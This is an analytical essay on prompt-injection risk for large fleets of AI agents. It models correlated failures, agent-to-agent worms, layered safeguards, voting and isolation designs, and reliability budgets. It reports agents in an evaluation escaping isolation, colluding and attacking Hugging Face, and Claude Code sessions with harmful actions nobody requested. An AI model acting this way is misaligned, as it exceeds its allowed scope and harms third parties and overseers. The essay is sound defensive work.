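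A larger fleet is therefore likely to attract more attackers, which raises the share of hostile documents it reads, so doubling the number of runs could more than double the expected number of compromises. Unlike accidental failures, attacks can also be timed to do the most damage. Attackers can keep an effective attack text secret, then plant it in many places on the same day.

In the competition, participants made about 200 attempts for each success against Opus 4.5, under conditions that helped them. That would be a lot of work to attack a single mailbox, but little work per attack if the resulting text can be used thousands of times.

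### Whether operators can notice and repair a shared flaw

The damage may be less than these calculations imply, because real attackers usually know less than the competition's participants did. The 50% rerun rate also applies to identical situations, so it is probably too high for a fleet whose owners give different instructions and have different data. These differences matter less for a standardised product, or when a template needs only small changes.

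Operators may also notice repeated attempts. Suppose somebody reports 1 in 100 compromises, so that on average the first report comes with the hundredth. If a planted text compromises 500 runs an hour, that takes about 12 minutes. If the operator then needs six hours to find and block the text, it will compromise another 3,000 runs. In this example, faster repair would reduce the damage much more than earlier detection. An attacker who stopped after 50 compromises would have about a 60% chance of going unreported.

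A shared flaw also helps the defender, because one repair can protect every run. If each run had a different flaw, each would need its own repair. An operator can block text known to trigger the flaw, rewrite the opening instructions or switch every run to a better model. Newer models can be considerably more resistant to prompt injection than the ones they replace, as Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) points out for Opus 5 and its predecessor.

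But a repair may stop the known attacks without removing the flaw. Russinovich's defence changes how a model processes the output of its tools, and it stopped every replayed attack on both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. In a separate test, though, an automated search tried 24 new wordings in each of 18 cases on the defended gpt-oss-20b, and in 13 of the cases it got the model to put the attacker's content into an otherwise legitimate tool call. A company that hosts its own model can repair it for every customer at once, but it can't update copies that other people have downloaded.

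### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

Runs can also become linked when agents communicate. If a compromised agent sends instructions that compromise the recipient, the recipient may pass them on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes two earlier demonstrations. Morris II showed that self-copying instructions can spread through applications built on language models, and Prompt Infection showed that they can pass directly between models in a multi-agent system.

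Whether such instructions spread widely depends on how many other agents each compromised agent goes on to compromise:

new compromises per agent = agents contacted per cycle × chance of success × cycles before cleanup

If this number is above 1, each round of compromises is larger than the last, at least until there are no new agents to reach. If it is below 1, the spread dies out. *AgentWorm* (2026) multiplies only the contacts and the chance of success, and says the spread grows if the result is above 1. That threshold is right if a compromised agent spreads the instructions for only one cycle. The paper also considers a scenario in which operators clean half of the compromised agents in each cycle. An agent then stays compromised for two cycles on average, so the instructions can spread if the product is above 0.5.

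The next table assumes five contacts per cycle, as *AgentWorm* does in its projection for 40,000 agents.

| Chance that a contact succeeds | Source of the rate | New compromises per agent, one cycle | New compromises per agent, two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Average attempt on Opus 4.5 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 8.5% | Average attempt on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 50% | Rerun of an attack that has worked | 2.5 | 5 |
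| 86% | *AgentWorm*'s tests with web content | 4.3 | 8.6 |

The average rates, which make an outbreak look unlikely, may be the wrong ones to use. Instructions that are already spreading have worked at least once, so if all the agents use the same model, the rerun rate may be a better estimate. None of the first three rates comes from a test of messages between agents, though. The calculation also assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts and are equally vulnerable. In a real network, a few agents with many contacts could speed up the spread, and resistant agents would slow it.

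Unlike a shared trigger, instructions that spread between agents raise the expected number of compromises. If each compromised agent compromises R others on average, and R is below 1, one initial compromise leads to about 1/(1 − R) in total. At R = 0.85, the total is almost seven, and an operator who counted only the agents that read the original planted text would miss almost six of them.

Agents can also influence one another without any text from an outsider. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI evaluation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the same attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to a METR investigation described in Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. One agent acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope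 but gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

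## Do added safeguards and repeated checks multiply the protection?

Operators can add safeguards around a model, such as a filter that screens incoming text or a second model that reviews each action. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss the same attack only 1 time in 10,000. A third would cut this to 1 in a million. But safeguards may share a weakness, and even a small overlap in what they miss removes most of the benefit.

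### A shared weakness sets a floor

Reliability engineers describe such overlaps with the beta-factor model, which they use for backup equipment such as two pumps that the same maintenance error could disable. Suppose each safeguard misses a share q of attacks, and a fraction β of those misses has a common cause that defeats both. The remaining misses are independent. Then

chance that both miss ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

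With q = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%, so both safeguards miss about 1 attack in 925. If the common cause defeats every safeguard, adding more cannot bring the rate below βq, which is 1 in 1,000 here.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards miss | Three safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
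| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

These are averages over a fixed mix of attacks. The two safeguards offer almost no protection against an attacker who finds the common cause, because that attacker can use it every time.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 random tests, every program ran on the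 same million further cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

Redundancy still helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The published counts imply that three programs picked at random would have lacked a correct majority in about 37 tests per million, roughly a nineteenth of a single program's failure rate. With independent failures, the figure would have been about one per million.

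Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding of the mathematics. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student overlooked a way three points can lie on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

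Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. They claim that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it never works. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programs were developed would do little to prevent shared failures. The question is relevant again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. Versions written by one model may share even more faults than the students' programs did.

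### Inputs that are hard for every version

Programmers don't have to communicate, or even think alike, for their programs to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it's enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a given input. If two programs come from programmers picked at random, both fail on that input with chance θ². Averaged over all inputs,

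chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction under independence. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard, so in practice two programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard enough that 10% of programs fail on it, and no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails 1 time in 1,000, and independence predicts that two will fail together 1 time in a million. The actual rate is 1 in 10,000.

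For two different kinds of safeguard, the variance becomes a covariance, which measures whether they tend to miss the same attacks. If they do, the pair performs worse than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The covariance can also be negative, as when one filter misses subtly worded attacks and the other catches them especially well. That pair would do better than two independent filters with the same miss rates. Differences in what the safeguards can detect therefore matter more than how many there are.

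### Anthropic's two layers

Anthropic uses two kinds of safeguard around Claude Opus 5. Probes inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A classifier then blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Some products combine the two in a setting called auto mode. Anthropic says the two fail independently because the probes act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions, so an attack has to defeat both.

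The design requires an attack to defeat both the probes and the classifier, but that doesn't make their failures statistically independent. The same attack may be unusually good at defeating each of them. For example, if a planted text reads like an ordinary business request and asks for an action that fits the task, the probes may miss the text and the classifier may miss the action.

Anthropic tested the probes in coding and computer use, and tested auto mode in the browser. The table gives the results for models with extended thinking. Its last column is the success rate with safeguards divided by the rate without them.

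| Test and safeguards | Model | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 29% |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 91% |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 72% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 65% |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 56% |
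| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 46% |
| Browser, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 0.25% |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 0% |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 0% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 0% |

If the attacks were equally good in both series, the last column estimates how often the safeguards missed an attack that would have succeeded against the model alone. For Opus 5 in coding, the probes missed about a third of these attacks. This doesn't show whether the probes and the model fail independently, because we would also have to know how often the probes miss attacks that fail against the model alone. If the probes miss about a third of those too, the failures are independent. If they miss only 3%, an attack that succeeds against Opus 5 alone is about ten times as likely as other attacks to get past the probes. The success rate with probes would be 0.18% in both cases.

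In coding, the probes removed about 70% of the successful attacks against three of the models but hardly any against Mythos 5, where about 36 successes in 8,000 attempts became 33. Had the probes worked as well as they did for the other models, about 11 would have remained. Successes cluster in a few scenarios, so luck may account for some of this gap, but probably not all of it. The attacks that succeed against Mythos 5 may also be the ones that the probes miss, or the probes may work less well with that model. Either way, an operator can't assume that a safeguard's benefit with one model carries over to another.

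The probes helped less in computer use. Successful attempts against Opus 5 fell from 15 to 7 out of 2,800, a difference that could be due to chance. Without extended thinking, the success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%, or one more success.

The original safeguards for Anthropic's Chrome extension also gave Claude Opus 4.5 little protection. In Anthropic's test with an adaptive attacker, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 7.6% of the time with those safeguards. Improved safeguards lowered the rate to 1.4%, so the number of layers is a poor guide to how much protection they add.

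The browser results are much better. Attackers succeeded about 406 times in 1,290 attempts against the unprotected Opus 4.8 and once against the same model in auto mode. That reduction could come from two independent layers that each missed 5% of the attacks, or from one layer that missed 1 in 400 and a second that added nothing. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to test the same attacks with no safeguards, with each layer alone, and with both. For the browser, its card gives results only with no safeguards and with both layers.

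A rate based on one success is also imprecise. Even if the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's earlier card for Opus 4.8 put the success rate in this test, with the safeguards of the time, at 0.5%, which means six or seven successes. The drop to one success may be partly luck.

Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the attack. VentureBeat notes that the 0.5% figure applied to Anthropic's own browser products, and that customers who build on the model directly don't get those safeguards. A company that overlooked this would be missing all of them in every run.

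The safeguards can still be effective. In the browser, they stopped nearly every attack that had worked without them. But an operator who multiplies miss rates from separate tests assumes the safeguards fail independently. Experiments can't justify that assumption at very high levels of reliability, as Butler and Finelli argue for aircraft-grade software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Operators can avoid the assumption by measuring the miss rate of the combined system.

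### A million steps without an error

Another safeguard is to ask the model the same question several times and choose among the answers by vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

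Each call to OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini produced one move. The model received the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, but not the rest of the history. *LEAD* (2026), which studies the same puzzle, describes this isolation as a way to stop errors from accumulating through the text the model has already produced. Meyerson and colleagues sampled answers for each step until one led every other by k votes.

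Let p be the chance that a single vote is correct, and assume that all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the votes are independent,

chance of choosing the wrong move = (1 − p)^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When 99% of votes are correct, each additional vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of error per step | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
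|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

The number of votes needed rises slowly, because a lead of k takes only slightly more than k votes on average when nearly all votes are correct. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three, since the model got roughly 1 vote in 1,000 wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

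### Steps on which the votes are wrong together

The formula requires the votes at each step to be independent and the correct answer to be more likely than the wrong one. Repeated voting finds the model's most common answer, whether or not it's correct. If only 40% of votes are correct at some step, requiring a three-vote lead picks the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a four-vote lead picks it only 16% of the time.

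Suppose every vote is wrong at 1 step in 10,000, and 99% of votes are correct at the other steps. With a required lead of four votes, the error rate per step would rise from about 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. A million-step task would then contain about 100 errors, and requiring a larger lead wouldn't help. Average vote accuracy would fall only from 99% to 98.99%, so it would hardly reveal the problem. In the beta-factor model, about 1% of the errors in single votes would have a common cause.

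Meyerson and colleagues saw a milder version of this. They expected that, if the votes were independent, the first two would both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The number of double errors was much higher when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced it, because excessive length and bad formatting were often signs of confused reasoning.

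One step still took 18 votes to settle. In two of the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The correct answer eventually won, but Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why that step was so much harder than the others. They suggest rewording the question between votes, or using different models, to make the errors less alike.

The puzzle had other features that suited it to voting. Each step had one correct move, the model had the rule for finding it, and a program could check whether two answers matched exactly. Two good summaries of a mailbox may have no sentence in common, so an email assistant would need another way to decide whether its votes agreed.

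### A planted document reaches every vote

A planted document is a shared cause of failure because every vote at a step is based on the same text. An attack that usually works will therefore usually win the vote. The next table assumes that all misled votes go to the attacker's action, that all other votes go to the correct one, and that an action needs a three-vote lead to win.

| Chance that the text misleads one vote | Chance that it wins the vote |
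|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.86% |

Voting protects well against unreliable attacks but makes reliable ones slightly more likely to succeed. An operator can't tell from an average attack success rate which kind it faces. If every planted text had a 0.5% chance of misleading any one vote, requiring a lead of three votes would cut the rate to about 1 in 8 million. If 1 text in 100 worked half the time and the rest never worked, the average would still be 0.5%, but voting wouldn't reduce it.

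The Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5 are closer to the second case, because attacks that had succeeded once often worked again. Votes from different models would be less alike, but those attacks often worked on other models too.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

An operator can also design the agent so that most of what it reads can't determine what it does. In the "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools.

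*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea in a system called CaMeL. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools to use and in what order. The second model reads the untrusted content and returns data, such as a date or a summary. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action that would break the operator's security rules.

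For the morning email summary, the program would fetch the forty messages, have the second model summarise them, and display the result. Since the program contains no step that sends mail, even a persuasive planted instruction can't make the agent forward the mailbox. It could still make the second model leave an urgent message out of the summary. The protection is also weaker for requests such as "do what my accountant's email asks", because the owner wants the message to determine the action.

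This protection makes the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL therefore lost about 1 in 12 of the tasks the agent could otherwise have done.

Less restrictive designs let the agent plan as usual but limit its tool calls. One of them, Progent, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Such limits can't stop an attack that needs only permitted actions. For example, an assistant allowed to email colleagues could still send them something harmful.

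Isolating untrusted text reduces the number of documents that could compromise an assistant, so its benefit, unlike that of an extra filter, doesn't depend on failures being independent. The expected number of compromises is proportional to the number of such documents. If an assistant reads 200 documents in a run but only two can influence its choice of actions, the expected number falls a hundredfold, provided that those two are no more likely to be hostile than the rest. Attackers would probably concentrate on the kinds of document that can still influence actions, which would reduce the gain. A flaw in the isolation rules or in the software that enforces them would also affect every run.

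Whether the loss of usefulness is worthwhile depends on how many compromises the design prevents. In the invented fleet of a million runs a month, a drop in task completion from 84% to 77% would mean 70,000 more failed tasks. If 1 document in 100,000 is hostile and attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, the fleet would average four compromises a month without the design. Preventing all of them would mean 17,500 more failed tasks per compromise prevented. If attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time, the average would be 630 compromises a month, and preventing all of them would mean about 111 more failed tasks per compromise prevented.

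## What per-step reliability would safe autonomy require?

An operator can work out how reliable an agent must be from how much harm the operator will accept. Keeping the chance of failure over 10,000 steps to 1% allows about one failure per million steps. If a fleet reads 100,000 hostile documents a year and the operator accepts one compromise a year, only 1 in 100,000 of those documents can succeed. That rate is 200 times lower than the 0.2% measured for Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. The acceptable rate is much higher for harms that somebody can undo and much lower for catastrophes.

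### One run and one user

Let L be the highest acceptable chance of failure in a run of n steps. If the steps fail independently with the same chance p, then

p = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/n) ≈ L/n

The approximation is close when L is small and, by the union bound, also safe when failures are linked.

Most current runs are far shorter than 10,000 steps. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of American use of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026, covering 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users. The median session lasted 4.2 minutes and included 13 tool calls, often spread over several requests.

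| Amount of work | Steps | Highest chance of failure per step, for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median Copilot session | 13 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Session longer than 90% of others | 111 | 1 in 11,000 |
| One Copilot user's sessions over a year | about 12,600 | 1 in 1.3 million |

The table counts each tool call as a step, because the agent made about one tool call for every call to the model. The last row is the week's average of 242 tool calls per user multiplied by 52. If people use the agent at the same rate all year, 10,000 steps is a little less than a year's work for one person's agent, so the limit of one failure in a million steps is relevant even if no single run is long.

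An agent would need about three days to take 10,000 steps without a break, at the pace Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded in *TraceLab*. In their own laboratory's use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the average request took 8.8 steps and about four minutes, or 27 seconds per step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only 1 in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Those figures are from the start of the year, and the stretches are getting longer. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, so software rather than the user approves the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default.

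Agents make far more than one error in a million steps. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong. Most such errors do no lasting harm, so a more useful error budget covers only irreversible actions. When Anthropic had Claude classify about a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps contains 80 irreversible actions, and a 1% limit per run allows a harmful mistake in 1 of every 8,000 of them. This budget works only if someone notices and fixes errors in the other 9,920 steps before they lead to an irreversible action.

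### A fleet of 100 million runs

For compromises, the four-factor formula can be turned around:

highest acceptable success rate = tolerated compromises per year / hostile documents read per year

Suppose a fleet of agents carries out 100 million runs a year and reads 100 documents in each, and 1 document in 100,000 is hostile. The fleet then reads 10 billion documents a year, of which 100,000 are hostile. If 0.2% of the hostile documents succeed, the operator can expect 200 compromises a year. To expect only one, the operator needs to reduce the attack success rate to 1 in 100,000.

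Real fleets are at least this large. The Copilot sample contained 774.7 million tool calls in one week, or about 40 billion a year at that pace. The sample covers only part of the use of GitHub Copilot, which passed 20 million users in 2025, according to *TraceLab*. If every tool result counted as a document and 1 in 100,000 were hostile, an attack success rate of 0.2% would produce about 800 compromises a year among the sampled users alone. Limiting compromises to one a year would require an attack success rate of about 1 in 400,000.

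That calculation probably overstates the danger for coding agents, because much of what they read is the output of their own commands. In the traces Zhu and colleagues collected, 76% of tool calls ran commands and another 20% edited, read or searched files. Web lookups were among the remaining 4%. If 4% of tool results contained text from strangers, the expected number of compromises would fall from 800 to about 32. The true share could be higher, since commands and files can also bring in outside text, for example when the agent installs a code package.

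### Which input matters most

The answer is most sensitive to the factor with the widest range of plausible values.

| Input | Low value | High value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents per run | 44 (tool calls per Copilot session) | 101 (tool calls per session in *TraceLab*) | 2.3 |
| Runs per year | 100 million (invented fleet) | 700 million (Copilot sample over a year) | 7 |
| Attack success rate | 0.2% (Opus 5, fixed set of attacks) | 31.5% (Opus 4.8, browser) | 160 |
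| Share of documents that are hostile | 1 in 10 million (assumed) | 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 10,000 |

An operator can read the first two inputs from its logs and narrow its estimate of the third by testing its model in its own product. The test should match the product because the same model's rate varies widely between uses. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking.

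Test results alone can't show whether current models are good enough, because that also depends on the share of documents that are hostile, which hasn't been measured. If 1 document in 10 million is hostile, attacks can succeed at most 1 time in 1,000 to keep the invented fleet to one compromise a year, and Opus 5's rate on the fixed set is within a factor of two of that. If 1 document in 1,000 is hostile, attacks can succeed at most 1 time in 10 million.

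### Budgets for different kinds of harm

Under a single limit of one compromise a year, a changed file counts as much as a damaged power grid. An operator could instead set a separate limit for each kind of harm by accepting the same expected yearly loss from each and dividing it by the loss per case. The next table does this for the invented fleet, with an accepted loss of $1 million a year for each kind of harm and invented losses per case. Each row shows the worst case, in which all 100,000 hostile documents are aimed at that harm.

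| Kind of harm | Loss per case | Tolerated cases | Highest acceptable success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible edit | $100 | 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 |
| Irreversible payment | $10,000 | 100 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| Leaked mailbox | $100,000 | 10 a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage to infrastructure | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100 million |

A success rate of 0.2% is well within the budget for reversible edits, but it's twice the budget for payments, 20 times the budget for mailboxes and 200,000 times the budget for infrastructure. Better training might close the gaps for payments and mailboxes. The gap for infrastructure is so large that an operator would have to keep such agents away from infrastructure controls or use something other than the model to control dangerous actions.

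These budgets must cover ordinary errors as well as attacks. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and rated the harm in each from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Among flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did. The rates across all sessions must be lower, probably much lower, because the safety systems flag suspicious sessions.

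### Aviation and industrial safety standards

Safety engineers usually state such limits per hour of operation. If each step takes 27 seconds and involves reading one document, the invented fleet's 10 billion documents a year take about 76 million hours. The fleet's limit can then be stated per hour and compared with two established standards.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and for equipment in continuous use, each level is ten times as strict as the one below. Aviation regulators require that a failure condition that could destroy a large airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

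| Standard or budget | Hours of operation per dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| Reversible edit | 7,600 |
| SIL 1 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Irreversible payment | 760,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 million to 10 million |
| Leaked mailbox | 7.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10 million to 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | 1 billion |
| Damage to infrastructure | 76 billion |

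The infrastructure budget is stricter than the aviation figure because it covers the whole fleet. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet that runs 76 million hours a year would still cause a catastrophe about once every 13 years.

Aviation regulators also worked backwards to get their figure. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that system failures in new designs should cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate. An operator with many kinds of agent, or many kinds of irreversible action, would have to divide its allowed failure rate among them in the same way.

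Neither standard transfers directly to attacks, because an attacker can time a failure to do the most damage, while a worn valve fails at a time unrelated to the damage it will cause. A manufacturer also can't satisfy IEC 61508 with a low failure count alone, since the standard regulates how engineers design and check the system.

### How reliable people are

People don't meet these budgets either. Companies that send simulated phishing emails to their own staff often find that a few percent of recipients click, although the rate depends heavily on the email. If people read the invented fleet's 100,000 hostile documents and fell for 3% of them, they would be misled 3,000 times a year, compared with 200 times for an agent that fell for 0.2%. The comparison is loose, because a click doesn't always lead to a theft and a text that fools a person may not fool a model. Human reliability handbooks,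 developed largely for nuclear plants, often assume that people make errors in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 routine actions.

Doing better than the person it replaces is a reasonable safety standard for an agent in one job, but it may be too low for many copies of the same model. Offices tolerate human error partly because people make different mistakes at different times, so a colleague may catch a strange payment request that fooled someone else. If a thousand copies of one model read that request, they may all accept it.

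People are also a poor safeguard for agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands. Once in each session, the organisers replaced a command with an obviously dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

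The published counts also show that the testers' review would have added little protection to auto mode. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those. If the testers and auto mode had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Requiring both approvals would have lowered the share of dangerous commands that ran from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison. However, its usage data shows that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, while they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People may therefore be more useful when they judge a few important decisions than when they approve hundreds of small ones.

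### Whether 99% is a failing grade

Simon Willison, who proposed the dual LLM pattern, considers statistical defences inadequate for security. In *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”* (2025), he writes that "99% is a failing grade" because an attacker will look for the 1% that works. In an earlier post, he compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can block SQL injection completely by sending the command and the text separately, and if they forget, fixing the mistake restores complete protection.

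The budgets partly support this view. A defence that stops 99% of attacks would let 1,000 succeed each year in the invented fleet, which is ten times the budget for payments and 100 times the budget for mailboxes, though well within the budget for reversible edits. But Willison's argument also takes into account that attackers choose their attacks. A defence that stops 99% of the attacks in a test may stop none of those that a determined person eventually plants, in which case the harm must be tolerable even at a success rate near 100%.

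Other experts doubt that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that it may never be possible to stop all such attacks, because language models inherently lack a boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's web-browsing agent, likewise says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" and compares it to scams aimed at people.

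This position rules out a budget of zero but is compatible with every row of the severity table. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model. OpenAI intends to keep lowering the rate by finding attacks before criminals do, and its agent asks the user to confirm actions such as purchases and emails. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused few dangerous commands, so an operator shouldn't assume that such confirmations cut the risk tenfold, though people may check a purchase more carefully than a line of code.

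Anthropic is more optimistic about its own safeguards. It commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test coding agents in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's comparable setting.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auto mode meets the stricter budgets. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Even without safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Also, 720 attempts are too few to distinguish a rate of zero from one many times higher than 1 in 100,000.

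Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger soon found a stronger attack, which makes Opus 5 run harmful code in auto mode. Rehberger claims that it works 80% of the time. The agent fails to notice what the code will do, but it never obeys an instruction from the attacker. The attack therefore isn't strictly a prompt injection, though the owner's loss is the same. If 1 in 1,000 of the invented fleet's hostile documents used an attack with that success rate, and all the others failed, the fleet would still have 80 compromises a year. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

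Willison accepts that models have improved. About 2,000 people tried to extract a secret by email from an assistant that used Claude Opus 4.6, and all 6,000 attempts failed. He still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

### Limiting what a compromise can do

Many security specialists would rather limit the damage from a compromise than wait for a nearly perfect model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires and enforcing the limits with ordinary software that planted text cannot override. David C relays a rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while an agent processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then forward the owner's mailbox.

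Such limits raise the acceptable success rate for attacks. Suppose the software refuses any payment above $100 unless the owner makes it personally. The loss per successful attack then falls from $10,000 to $100, so the highest acceptable success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The model doesn't have to improve, and the limit would hold against an attack that nobody has seen before. The calculation assumes that an attacker can't make the same agent pay $100 repeatedly, so the software also has to limit the total.

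This is less convenient, since an owner who often pays larger bills would have to step in each time. Some harms are also harder to limit than a payment. A leaked password, for example, can open everything it protects. If a task needs broad access to secrets and the ability to send data out, the operator has to either get the attack success rate very low or not use an agent.

### A limit on losses that happen together

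A target for the average step can't prevent a disaster in which many runs fail at once. The linked fleet from the earlier comparison met a limit of one expected compromise a year, but when it failed, it lost 100 runs together. An operator needs a separate limit on the largest loss from one cause:

largest loss ≈ runs exposed per hour × hours until the attack is stopped × chance that it works × loss per run

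Suppose 10,000 agent runs an hour open a page with planted text that works half the time, and each success leaks a mailbox at a cost of $100,000. If the operator takes six hours to stop the attack, 30,000 mailboxes leak, at a cost of $3 billion. If the operator could survive a loss of only $10 million, it would have to stop the attack within 72 seconds, by which time 200 runs would have opened the page and 100 mailboxes would have leaked.

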